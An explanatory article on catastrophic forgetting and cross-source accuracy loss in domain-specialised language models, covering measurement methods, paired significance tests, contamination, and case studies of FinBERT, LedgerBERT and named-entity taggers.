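# How domain-specialised language models lose accuracy on text from outside their domain, and how this is tested

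## How models are specialised and how a loss of accuracy is measured

Domain specialisation is the further training of a general language model on text or tasks from one subject area, such as finance, medicine or law. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on a very large and mixed body of text. Most then train it further on instructions paired with good replies, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. A bank or hospital that wants better results on its own documents seldom repeats this whole process, and instead continues training a finished general model.

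The base model is the general model before specialist training, and the specialised model is the result of that training. Engineers also use "base model" more narrowly, for a model that has had no instruction training. The broader sense is more useful for measuring a loss of accuracy, because the specialised model is compared with whatever model its specialist training started from.

Specialised models often improve on text from their own domain (in-domain text) and sometimes get worse on other text (out-of-domain text). In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described an extreme case, in which small neural networks abruptly lost what they had learned when they learned something new. This effect is still called catastrophic forgetting, though the losses in current language models are mostly smaller. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and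 colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 combinations of model and further training. They found low to moderate losses across other subjects in general models that developers had trained further on code or mathematics, with larger losses in the mathematics models.

### Three ways to specialise a model

Continued pretraining trains a model further on its original task, predicting the next token, using a large body of unlabelled text from the domain. It normally updates all of the model's weights. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, names the loss of general-domain abilities as the main risk. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) traces the observation to work from 2020, in which further training on domain text improved performance on the domain's tasks but could reduce it on general ones.

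Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs, such as a headline and the label "negative". Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model to make the desired outputs more probable.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's existing weights and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly. While the adapter is in place, however, the model uses W + BA on every text, so its answers on other subjects can still get worse even though W is frozen.

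The three methods overlap, because LoRA determines which weights are trained, while continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning differ in their training material. *The Road of Adaptive AI for Precision in Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that continued pretraining can itself use LoRA, on a small set of processors. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) does this with Portuguese well-drilling reports. Raw reports are very different from the conversations that teach a model to follow instructions, so training on them may damage that ability. The paper therefore tests two approaches. The first trains the adapter directly on the instruction-tuned model. The second trains it on the base version, which had no instruction training, and then attaches it to the instruction-tuned one. The second approach may work because the two versions have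 very similar weights.

### Why training on one kind of text changes answers on another

A language model uses the same weights to answer questions about bond yields, cooking and French grammar, so adjusting those weights to make one answer more probable can also change its other answers.

The size of the shift has a simple approximation for a single training step. Let *u* be the text in the training step and *o* some other text, and let p(u) and p(o) be the probabilities that the model gives to the right next token in each. The gradient ∇ log p(u) is a list with one entry per weight, giving the direction and strength of the change that would raise p(u). Training moves the weights along that list, scaled by the learning rate η. To a first approximation, then:

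change in log p(o) ≈ η × [∇ log p(o) · ∇ log p(u)]

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, the step on *u* also helps with *o*; if it is negative, the step hurts, and if it is near zero, the step has little effect on *o*. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) bases its whole account of forgetting on this one-step interaction. Specialisation consists of many such steps, each scaled by the learning rate. The pattern of which examples affect which others may be fairly steady. In an experiment with handwritten digits, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that the similarity between two examples, measured through their gradients, changed little during training.

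There is some evidence that fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at another when the two rely heavily on the same components. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models of 124 million to 7 billion weights on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, updating all weights each time. They then corrupted the inputs and estimated which internal connections each task depended on. The layers that changed most in training were largely not those that mattered most for the task, so the amount of change in a layer is a poor guide to what the model has gained or lost there.

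*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) considers three explanations for the loss of accuracy after fine-tuning and derives a different prediction from each. If new facts interfere with old ones through overlapping representations, the losses should cluster among things that are close in meaning. If the model is running out of capacity, the losses should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. If fine-tuning has taught the model to answer whether or not it has grounds to, any unfamiliar facts should cause similar losses. The three can also operate together. Some of the loss may be spurious forgetting, the subject of *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), in which the knowledge is still stored and can be recovered.

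### Forgetting and the cross-source gap

Forgetting compares two models on one test:

forgetting = base model's score − specialised model's score

Retention expresses the same comparison as a percentage:

retention = 100 × specialised model's score ÷ base model's score

The cross-source gap compares one model on two tests:

cross-source gap = model's score on source A − same model's score on source B

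An invented example illustrates how far apart these can be. Suppose a base model and a version specialised in finance are scored on the same two tests by percentage of correct answers.

| | General text | Finance text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70 | 60 |
| Specialised model | 64 | 80 |

Forgetting is the drop down the general column, 70 − 64 = 6 points, and retention is 64 ÷ 70, or 91%. The cross-source gap is the difference along the bottom row, 80 − 64 = 16 points. Treating this gap as the accuracy lost outside finance through specialisation would overstate the loss by 10 points. The base model scored 10 points lower on finance than on general text, so specialisation shifted the difference between the two scores by 26 points, 20 of which came from improvement on finance.

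If the specialised model scored 70 and 86 instead, the gap would still be 16 points, but there would be no forgetting. If it scored 64 on both tests, the gap would disappear, but the 6 points of forgetting would remain. The gap therefore cannot show whether training reduced accuracy, which can only be determined by comparison with the base model's score on the same test.

A gap between a model's scores inside and outside its domain is also weak evidence that it performs badly on unfamiliar text, because the outside test may just be harder. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical model trained on source A, which scores 90 on A and 75 on source B. The paper calls this 15-point gap the source drop. A model trained on B would score only 80 on B, so 10 of the 15 points reflect B's difficulty and 5 reflect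 the move from one source to another. On source C, the model trained on A also scores 75, so the source drop is the same, but it outperforms a model trained on C, which scores 70.

Calderon and colleagues then measured over 14,000 such moves, with 21 models and seven tasks. Among fine-tuned models, the difference in difficulty between the two sources accounted for between 27% and 96% of the variation in the source drop, depending on the task. Average scores still fell, and differences in difficulty don't explain this fall because each dataset was used for both training and testing, so those differences cancel out in the averages. For a large version of DeBERTa, the average fell by 2 points (96 to 94) on classifying the sentiment of reviews and by 22 points (72 to 50) on the finer task of finding the opinion about each feature of a product.

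Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers and concluded that "domain" has no precise definition; researchers use it for topic, genre, formality and more. Bhatt, Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *On the Universality of Deep Contextual Language Models*, separate domain, which brings specialised vocabulary, from medium of expression, such as a formal email or a social media post. The distinction matters for a specialised model because text in one domain can come from many sources. A model that does well on annual reports may make errors on a social media post about the same company because of the post's slang and missing punctuation rather than its financial content.

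### When the texts change and when the right answers change

Two sources can differ in their texts or in which labels are correct for them. Here p(x) is how often each kind of text x occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability that label y is correct for text x. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. For instance, posts on two social platforms may differ in length and subject, while a given post expresses the same sentiment on either.

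Under concept shift, the probability of a label given the text, p(y|x), changes, so the same text gets a different correct label. Hupkes and colleagues call this label shift and give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting articles into local and world news, where the correct label depends on the city in which the newspaper is published.

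Covariate shift and concept shift often occur together, but a low score should be interpreted differently for each. Under a covariate shift the task stays the same, so errors on the new texts are failures to generalise. Under a concept shift, a model may be consistently applying the rules of its training data to a test that follows different rules. Greater skill would not fix this, but stating the domain in the prompt, such as the kind of review, might. Hupkes and colleagues explain that adding the domain to the input can turn a concept shift into a covariate shift.

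### Sampling error and paired comparison

The questions in a test are a sample of those its makers could have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula for the standard error, √(s(1 − s)/n), where *s* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of independent questions. For a score of 70% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from roughly 67% to 73%.

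The difference between two models' scores has more sampling error than either score alone. If the scores of 70 and 64 in the invented example are treated as independent, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 2.1 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 10. With the same standard error, a fall of 3 points would be indistinguishable from chance.

But the scores are not independent when both models answer the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to exams: a score of 60% against 50% means more when two students sat the same paper than when they sat papers from different years, because one year's questions may have been easier. A paired comparison uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the specialised model loses 65 answers that the base model had right and gains 35 that it had wrong,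 a net fall of 3 percentage points on 1,000 questions. The standard error is now 1.0 point, so the fall is clear. If training had made no difference overall, each of those 100 changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and 65 or more losses would occur only about twice in a thousand tries.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) developed this test in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to check whether compressing a model had damaged it. The test could detect falls as small as 0.3 points. They calculate that ignoring the pairing typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, assuming that only about a tenth of the answers change. Specialisation probably changes more answers than compression does, which would reduce the advantage of pairing. With 300 changed answers out of 1,000, the standard error of the difference would be back up to 1.7 points.

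Many models choose their words partly at random, so their answers differ between runs. Wang found that this noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, but averaging over repeated runs reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging, and 2 to 4 points with both. Related questions increase the error, so a thousand questions about fifty annual reports measure accuracy less precisely than a thousand unrelated questions would. In a reading test with several questions on each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the estimate that treats the questions as independent.

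Comparing answers question by question also reveals losses that the total score hides. In the invented example, the specialised model's 6-point drop to 64 could come from 100 lost answers and 40 gained, or from 200 lost and 140 gained. As *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) notes, the two scores alone do not show how many answers were lost. Harmon and colleagues argue that the lost answers are what matter, because knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

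They also correct for guessing. If a model without the answer picks evenly among four options, a score of 70% means that it had the answers to 60% of the questions and guessed another 10% correctly. If the score then falls to 64%, luck alone would turn about 36 answers in 1,000 from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right. Subtracting these from 100 lost and 40 gained answers leaves 64 lost and 4 gained. Real models do not guess so evenly, so the correction is rough, but it shows how many of the changed answers in a multiple-choice test can be noise.

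### What a fair test holds fixed

A fall in score measures forgetting only if everything except the specialist training stays the same. The base model, for example, has to be the exact version that the specialist training started from. If a medical model was trained from a version without instruction training and the tester compares it with the chat version, the difference in score also includes the effect of instruction training.

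The prompt and the answer format must also match across models. Harmon and colleagues gave all their models the same request for step-by-step reasoning and the same multiple-choice format. Models without instruction training also got a few worked examples, only to teach them the format. In a supplementary test without such examples, a model specialised in code might answer the question "Who was the president of the US?" and then continue with lines of program code, sometimes with the answer buried inside them, where a scoring program has trouble finding it. Such a model has become worse at following instructions, but a low score on a history test would look like a loss of historical knowledge.

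Scoring software can mark correct answers wrong. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, ran the official solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, through a widely used testing program, which marked only about 70% of them correct. After a repair, it marked them all correct. Such errors may not cancel out when two models are compared, because specialisation can change how a model writes its answers.

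Finally, the test questions should be held out, which means using them neither for training nor for choosing between versions of the model. Contamination is the presence of test material in the training data. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of test questions, paraphrases of them, and questions drawn from the same underlying distribution, such as another random part of the same benchmark. Fine-tuning on one half of a dataset and testing on the other half is an example of the third kind. This is the usual way to obtain an in-domain score, and one reason such a score is weak evidence of accuracy on text from any other source. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), test questions reach the training data through scraped copies of the benchmark files, blog posts that discuss the solutions, instruction-training sets with similar questions,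 and deliberate inclusion to raise a score.

Contamination can hide forgetting or make it appear where no skill was lost, depending on where it entered. General test questions in the specialist training data raise the specialised model's score and hide forgetting. The same questions in the base model's original training data can make the score fall after specialisation without a loss of skill. Schaeffer and colleagues showed this second effect with small models of 34 to 344 million weights, using training text that contained up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum, but they fell sharply when the experimenters reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which showed that the models had memorised the solutions. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems then lowered the test error of models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test and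 raised it for models trained on more than 10. Yet on altered problems that appeared nowhere in the training data, fine-tuning improved the models' predictions of the solutions in 14 of 17 conditions. The models had become better at the mathematics while losing the memorised text, but comparing results on the original test before and after fine-tuning would have shown only the loss.

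## Sentiment classifiers trained on financial news

FinBERT is a small language model that classifies sentences about companies as positive, negative or neutral. Araci (2019) built it from BERT, a general model with 110 million weights that Google had trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books. BERT learns to predict hidden words rather than the next word. Its training hides a random 15% of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides.

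To specialise BERT, Araci first continued its pretraining on 46,143 Reuters news articles from 2008 to 2010, about 29 million words, selected by financial keywords. Araci then added a classification layer and trained the whole model on 3,101 labelled sentences from the Financial PhraseBank dataset. The classification layer is a small set of new weights that converts BERT's internal summary of a sentence into probabilities for the three labels.

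Training on the labelled sentences accounts for almost all of FinBERT's accuracy. Araci used ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the PhraseBank and testing on the remaining tenth, with each tenth held out in turn. FinBERT labelled 86% of the sentences correctly, compared with 85% for a version not trained on the Reuters articles. On sentences whose annotators all agreed, the scores were 97% and 96%. Araci suspected that plain BERT was already so good at this task that training on the Reuters articles could add little.

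Araci also took three precautions against catastrophic forgetting: training the upper layers first, giving the lower layers smaller learning rates, and raising the overall learning rate gradually before lowering it. Together they increased accuracy from 83% to 86% and stopped the error on validation sentences from climbing after the first pass through the data. Both measurements come from PhraseBank sentences. They are evidence of less overfitting, meaning that the model relied less on peculiarities of its training sentences, but Araci did not test whether BERT kept its abilities on other text.

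### What a positive label means

Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013), in *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, compiled the PhraseBank from English-language news about companies listed on the Helsinki stock exchange. Three researchers and 13 master's students at a business school labelled its roughly 5,000 sentences, with five to eight people labelling each one. They were asked to judge, from an investor's viewpoint, whether the news might have a positive, negative or neutral influence on the share price, using only the information in the sentence. Sentences whose sentiment had no financial relevance counted as neutral.

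Film and product reviews express sentiment mostly through adjectives and adverbs, whereas sentiment in financial news depends more on the direction of events. Malo and colleagues explain that a report of a 10 million profit is neutral, but a report that profit rose sharply is positive. The direction has to be read together with what is changing, because a rise in liabilities is bad news.

The same words can therefore earn different labels in the two settings, as three invented sentences illustrate.

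| Sentence | Likely label in company news | Likely label in a film review |
|---|---|---|
| The chairman's farewell speech was beautiful and deeply moving. | Neutral: no bearing on the share price | Positive: praise for a scene |
| The firm sacks half its staff and doubles its profit. | Positive: profit is rising | Neutral: a summary of the plot |
| The second half was wildly unpredictable. | Negative: erratic results worry investors | Positive: praise for a plot full of surprises |

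A classifier that always gives the company-news label labels company news correctly, but it would get all three sentences wrong in film reviews. Because this is a concept shift, a low score for FinBERT on film reviews would be weak evidence of forgetting. A model that had kept all of BERT's abilities would make the same mistakes if it followed the PhraseBank's labelling rules.

The labels FinBERT learned to reproduce reflect an investor's reading of a sentence, which is also a poor guide to the share price. *FinMarBa* (2025) argues that human annotators may not know enough to judge how the market will react to news, and proposes labels based on real market reactions. Karaoglu and Gowda (2026), in *Can News Predict the Market?*, used several sentiment models to predict from news whether a company's share price would rise, fall or stay roughly level over the next 1 to 31 days. On 192 test cases,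 FinBERT was right 35.9% of the time, while always answering "level" would have been right 48.4% of the time. FinBERT correctly predicted one of the 38 falls. Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, applied 12 sentiment models to 221 earnings announcements and found no significant correlation between any model's output and the next day's share return.

### FinBERT against general models on the PhraseBank

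Before their stock-price experiment, Karaoglu and Gowda tested five models on the PhraseBank. FinGPT is a generative language model that its developers adapted to financial news with LoRA. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B are general models. RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT; the version they tested was trained to judge whether one statement follows from another and had no training in financial sentiment. The table gives the percentage of correct labels at three levels of agreement among the annotators.

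| Model | All 4,846 sentences | 3,453 sentences with at least 75% agreement | 2,264 unanimous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinGPT | 92.0 | 96.8 | 98.7 |
| FinBERT | 89.0 | 94.7 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 87.9 | 92.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.4 | 88.0 | 92.0 |
| RoBERTa | 61.1 | 63.9 | 67.3 |

FinBERT leads Llama 3.1 8B by 8.6 points on the full set and by 5.1 on the unanimous sentences. The F1 score for a label combines the share of sentences with that label that a model finds and the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct. On the unanimous sentences, FinBERT's F1 is 11 points higher than Llama's for positive sentences but about 1 point lower for negative ones. Llama therefore recognises bad financial news about as well as FinBERT does, and the two models differ mainly in how they classify good news.

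The annotators also had trouble separating positive sentences from neutral ones. In a trial on 150 sentences, pairs of annotators agreed 75.2% of the time on this distinction, compared with 98.7% for positive versus negative. Malo and colleagues attribute the difficulty to "company glitter" in corporate announcements, which is hard to tell from real good news. FinBERT was trained on thousands of these annotators' labels, which a general model has not seen. Part of FinBERT's lead therefore probably comes from learning the PhraseBank's labelling conventions, in addition to any better handling of financial language.

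The scores of FinBERT and FinGPT in the table are also not held-out scores, because both models were trained on PhraseBank sentences. If the published FinBERT follows the split Araci describes, 64% of the dataset was used for training and another 16% for choosing between versions of the model, which leaves about 970 sentences used for neither. The direct effect on FinBERT's score looks modest. It scores 89.0% on all sentences, compared with 86% in Araci's cross-validation, and the two figures are nearly the same on sentences on which all annotators agreed.

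Even Araci's cross-validation is a narrow test, because the test sentences came from the same pool as the training sentences, with the same companies, kind of news report and annotators. Malo and colleagues had also discarded every sentence that contained no entry from their list of financial and sentiment-bearing terms. The unanimous subset leaves out every sentence on which the annotators disagreed, which is more than half of the PhraseBank, so a score of 97% on it overstates how well the model would do on ordinary news.

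Bisharat and Hean avoided part of the problem by comparing general models with FinBERT-Tone, a financial model that had not trained on the PhraseBank. FinBERT-Tone is built on a second FinBERT, separate from Araci's, which Yang, Uy and Huang introduced in *FinBERT* (2020) and trained on 4.9 billion tokens of corporate reports, earnings call transcripts and analyst reports. It then learned to classify sentiment from 10,000 labelled sentences in analyst reports.

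On the 2,264 unanimously labelled sentences, FinBERT-Tone scored 91.7% and Qwen 2.5, a general model with 3 billion weights and no training for this task, scored 92.1%. The difference was about nine sentences and was not statistically significant in a paired test. Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger commercial model, scored 93.6%, which was also not significantly different from Qwen's score. The four models that had trained on the PhraseBank scored between 97.2% and 99.9%, but Bisharat and Hean warn that the models' exposure to the test sentences may explain part of these high scores.

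A difference of 0.4 points would mean little, because the testing procedure can change a score by more than that. Mistral 7B scored 92.0% on these 2,264 sentences in Karaoglu and Gowda's study and 88.7% in Bisharat and Hean's. That difference of about 75 sentences must come from the prompt, the model version or the scoring.

### The missing test on general text

There appears to be no well-controlled published test of FinBERT on general sentiment, such as in film reviews (the subject of SST-2, a standard dataset), product reviews or everyday tweets. Broader financial benchmarks do not cover general sentiment either. In *EcoFinBench*, Ahrens, Gorduza and McMahon (2025) tested a wide range of models on several datasets, all from economics and finance.

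Testing whether FinBERT loses accuracy on SST-2 would need some care. The original BERT has no classification layer for sentiment, so it provides no baseline for measuring a drop in FinBERT's accuracy. FinBERT's classification layer is trained to follow the PhraseBank's labelling rules. SST-2 has only positive and negative labels, while 59% of PhraseBank sentences are neutral, so FinBERT's score would depend heavily on how the tester counted its neutral answers.

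A fairer test would attach a new classification layer to both BERT and FinBERT, train both on the same film reviews and compare them on held-out reviews. Even this could miss a loss caused by specialisation, since retraining all the weights on thousands of reviews might reverse it before the comparison. Freezing the two models and training only the new layers would show more clearly what specialisation had changed.

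Hernandez Cruz, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *DLT-Corpus*, ran a roughly similar test on LedgerBERT, their model specialised for text about blockchains and similar shared databases, and concluded that it had kept its general abilities. They made LedgerBERT by continuing the pretraining of SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific papers, on 37,440 papers, 49,023 patents and 22 million social media posts. On finding technical terms in scientific papers about the field, F1 rose from 0.289 to 0.299.

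To check for forgetting, Hernandez Cruz and colleagues used 23,301 headlines and short descriptions from cryptocurrency news, a type of text absent from the pretraining data. Readers of a news site had voted on whether each item was good or bad for the market. The researchers retrained each model on 90% of the items and tested it on the other 10%. LedgerBERT scored 0.590 and SciBERT 0.591, a relative difference of 0.2%. On two other sets of labels, based on readers' votes about the articles' content and quality, LedgerBERT scored 2.3% below SciBERT and 0.9% above it, respectively. The researchers interpret these results as specialisation without catastrophic forgetting.

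SciBERT is the right model to compare LedgerBERT with, but cryptocurrency news is a poor test of general ability. Although the source was new, LedgerBERT had just trained on more than a billion tokens of social media posts about the same subject. The test would be unlikely to reveal a loss of accuracy on text about films, or about medicine, which SciBERT's scientific training covered. Gains in cryptocurrency vocabulary could also have offset a loss elsewhere, and retraining on some 21,000 labelled items could have repaired any damage.

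The test also barely separates good models from mediocre ones. Plain BERT scored 0.577 on market direction and DistilBERT, a smaller and weaker version of it, scored 0.570. All four models scored within 2.1 points of one another, and if these scores are accuracies, each has a standard error of about 1 point on the 2,330 test items. About half of the items are neutral because the researchers gave that label to everything between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the vote. A model that always answered "neutral" would therefore score around 0.50, and on the labels for content all four models scored between 0.502 and 0.514. A test on which every model does about as well as a constant answer cannot show that one of them has lost no accuracy. The results support the narrower claim that LedgerBERT can learn to classify cryptocurrency news about as well as SciBERT can.

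### Microblogs and reworded sentences

There is more evidence on how financial models perform on other kinds of financial text than on text from outside finance. Araci tested FinBERT on 1,174 financial headlines and tweets, but retrained it on that dataset first, so the result does not show how well a model trained only on news classifies tweets.

In *Is Domain Adaptation Worth Your Investment?* (2021), Peng, Chersoni and colleagues also retrained their models for each dataset, but they included plain BERT throughout. They compared it with two versions of Yang, Uy and Huang's FinBERT, one further pretrained from BERT and one pretrained from scratch with a financial vocabulary. The table shows percentage accuracy on PhraseBank news and on two collections of short posts from Twitter and StockTwits, a social network for investors.

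| Model | PhraseBank (2,264 sentences) | FinTextSen (2,488 posts) | StockSen (20,675 posts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.6 | 83.0 | 78.7 |
| FinBERT, continued from BERT | 96.9 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| FinBERT, from scratch | 96.7 | 83.1 | 76.4 |

The continued FinBERT is 17 points less accurate on StockSen than on the PhraseBank, and BERT is 18 points less accurate. Since each model had been trained on the kind of text it was tested on, the difference mostly reflects how hard the StockSen posts are to label. Irony is one cause. For example, all the models misread a post that reported a falling share price and ended with "awesome". The gains from financial pretraining are small compared with the variation between runs. On FinTextSen, the continued FinBERT scores 1.4 points higher than BERT, but both have standard deviations of more than 2 points.

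A classifier can also be tested by rewording sentences, since the correct answer should stay the same if the meaning does. *Battle of Transformers* (Turetken and Leippold, 2024) tested FinBERT and FinGPT on paraphrased sentences from three public datasets. According to tommijohnsen's review of the study, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, FinBERT changed its answer on 30% of PhraseBank sentences, 54% of items in a set of financial tweets and 50% in a set of financial headlines. FinBERT had not been trained on the tweets or the headlines. FinGPT changed 22% of its answers on the PhraseBank and just over 40% on the other two sets.

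These rates describe a worst case, because the study was a deliberate attack on the models and ordinary rewording would do less harm. The contrast between sources is still some evidence that FinBERT depends partly on the PhraseBank's typical phrasing. Paraphrasing the PhraseBank sentences cut its accuracy from 97.2% to 71.0%, so a high score on the originals did not mean that the model could handle the same facts in other words. One of Araci's own examples is also consistent with this dependence. FinBERT labelled a sentence negative when it reported a loss of €0.3 million after an earlier loss of €2.2 million, although a shrinking loss is good news.

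The higher rates on tweets and headlines may also reflect ambiguity in the texts. A model's answers change more easily when its confidence is low, and ambiguous text can lower confidence just as unfamiliar text can. Testing a classifier trained on tweets in the same way would help to separate the two effects, much as Calderon and colleagues used models trained on each source to measure that source's difficulty.

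### How accuracy changes from month to month

Financial language also changes with the market, so a classifier can lose accuracy even on the source it was trained on. Guo, Hu and Yang (2023), in *Predict the Future from the Past?*, studied 418,893 StockTwits posts from 2014 to 2016 that their writers had marked as bullish (expecting a rise) or bearish (expecting a fall). They trained models on each month's posts, then tested them on unused posts from that month and on posts from the next. Nearly every month was the training month in one pair and the following month in another, so differences in difficulty between months should largely cancel out over the 35 pairs.

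The table shows the average F1 score across the two labels. Some models were trained afresh on the latest month's data alone, while others continued training from the previous month's weights. FinBERT here is the model by Yang, Uy and Huang.

| Model | Latest month only: same month | Latest month only: next month | Updated monthly: same month | Updated monthly: next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.5 | 67.8 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
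| RoBERTa | 74.3 | 70.3 | 80.4 | 77.9 |
| FinBERT | 71.0 | 65.6 | 76.7 | 73.3 |

All of these models did worse one month later, and most of the fall was on bearish posts, which were rarer. FinBERT's F1 for bearish posts dropped from 50.7 to 41.2 when it was trained only on the latest month. A third approach, training a new model on all the posts so far, reduced the average fall to about 1 point but gave lower scores than monthly updating. GPT-3.5, which was given only two example posts in its prompt, did not get worse. It scored 66.4 on the same month and 67.5 on the next, though its original training data may have included posts from those years.

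Company names help explain the drops in accuracy. Among posts that mentioned Tesla, the proportion that were bullish rose and fell with the company's share price. A model trained on a month when Tesla posts were mostly bullish can learn to treat the word "Tesla" as a sign of a bullish post, which makes it less accurate when sentiment changes. Guo and colleagues found that many of the 30 words that mattered most to a simple word-counting classifier were company names and other words with no sentiment of their own. BERT and RoBERTa also lost significantly more accuracy when the link between words and labels had changed more between the training and test months.

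The StockTwits experiment also suggests that specialisation itself may reduce accuracy. With all three training methods, FinBERT scored 2.2 to 2.5 points below BERT on the next month's posts, although both learned from the same training posts. FinBERT's earlier training on corporate reports and analysts' prose may have prepared it poorly for investors' slang. Whether this counts as forgetting depends on which FinBERT Guo and colleagues used. In Peng and colleagues' tests on StockTwits posts, the version that continued from BERT was slightly more accurate than BERT. The version trained from scratch was less accurate, but it could not have forgotten BERT's abilities because it never had them.

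## An entity tagger trained on company filings and tested on news and tweets

A cross-source test measures one model's accuracy on text from several sources. Most of the controls it needs come from three benchmarks published between 2017 and 2020.

### From matched genres to controls for difficulty

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, introduced MultiNLI, a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. In this task, a model decides whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. The first sentences come from ten genres, such as fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. Models are trained on five genres and tested on all ten, with separate scores for the genres in the training data (the matched set) and the other five (the mismatched set). Crowdworkers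 wrote the second sentences in nearly the same way for every genre, which keeps the task constant while the texts change.

The best of three early models scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set, but it had trouble with text further from its training data. It scored 60.7% on image captions from an older dataset, while a copy trained on captions scored 86.7%. The genres also differed in difficulty. A simple model trained only on telephone calls did slightly better on face-to-face conversations than on telephone calls.

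Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, started from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a stretch of words from the passage. They used SQuAD's original procedure to collect new questions about Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, and tested over 100 existing models on them. Average scores were 3.8 points lower on the New York Times questions than on SQuAD, 14.0 points lower on Reddit and 17.4 points lower on Amazon.

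As a first control, models were tested on the new Wikipedia questions. Their scores differed from the original scores by only 1.5 points on average, so collecting new questions had little effect by itself. As a second control, the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each source themselves. Their scores fell by 0.1 points on the New York Times, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon, so unanswerable or ambiguous questions cannot explain most of the models' losses. However, human scores do not show how well a model trained on Reddit posts would have done on the Reddit questions.

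Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) made that comparison central to *WILDS*, their benchmark of ten datasets ranging from satellite photographs to product reviews. They argue that a model's low score on a new source should be compared with the score, on the same test, of a model that has trained on that source. In one dataset, models find heads of wheat in photographs of fields. The heads are harder for any model to find in regions where wheat grows more densely. A model trained on other regions scored 49.6%, and one whose training data included the test regions scored 63.3%. The difference of 13.7 points is a fair estimate of the accuracy lost by moving to new regions.

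This control can also show that the change of source did not cause a drop in accuracy. Koh and colleagues found large differences in accuracy across racial groups and locations in a dataset of New York police stops. Training models on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences, so they suspect that the data for those groups is noisier. The control needs many labelled examples from the test source, and Koh and colleagues could use it for only four of their datasets, all of them images. Calderon and colleagues later provided much of the missing evidence for text by measuring 14,000 moves between sources.

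### Cross-source tests in 2025 and 2026

Several recent tests use named entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and labelling each one by type, such as person, organisation or location. *Konooz* (2025) reports drops of 29% to 38% for Arabic taggers across ten domains. *YoNER* (2026) trains a Yoruba tagger on each source and tests it on every other. It also gives each tagger's score on its own source, which makes such drops easier to interpret. These scores were 84.9% for the Bible but only 50.3% for Wikipedia, so a tagger trained on another source that scores 50% on Wikipedia may have lost almost no accuracy because of the difference in source.

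Labelling rules complicate matters further because each dataset has its own. *MedPath* (2025), which covers biomedical text, tests leaving one dataset out of training separately from leaving out every dataset from a domain. Accuracy can drop in the first test even though the training data covered the domain.

Brinner, Cimiano and colleagues (2026), in *NER-D*, found that a dataset's labels and annotation procedure mattered more than its domain. They tested four models on 13 German datasets. Given only instructions, the models scored between 52 and 56 out of 100 on one medical dataset and between 23 and 28 on another, while agricultural texts were about as easy as Wikipedia biographies. They then used LoRA to train three of the models on each of the 12 datasets that were large enough. Scores rose by an average of 26 points when a name had to match exactly, but by only 17 when near matches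 also counted. About a third of the gain thus came from learning where the annotators began and ended a name, such as whether they included "the" in "the European Court".

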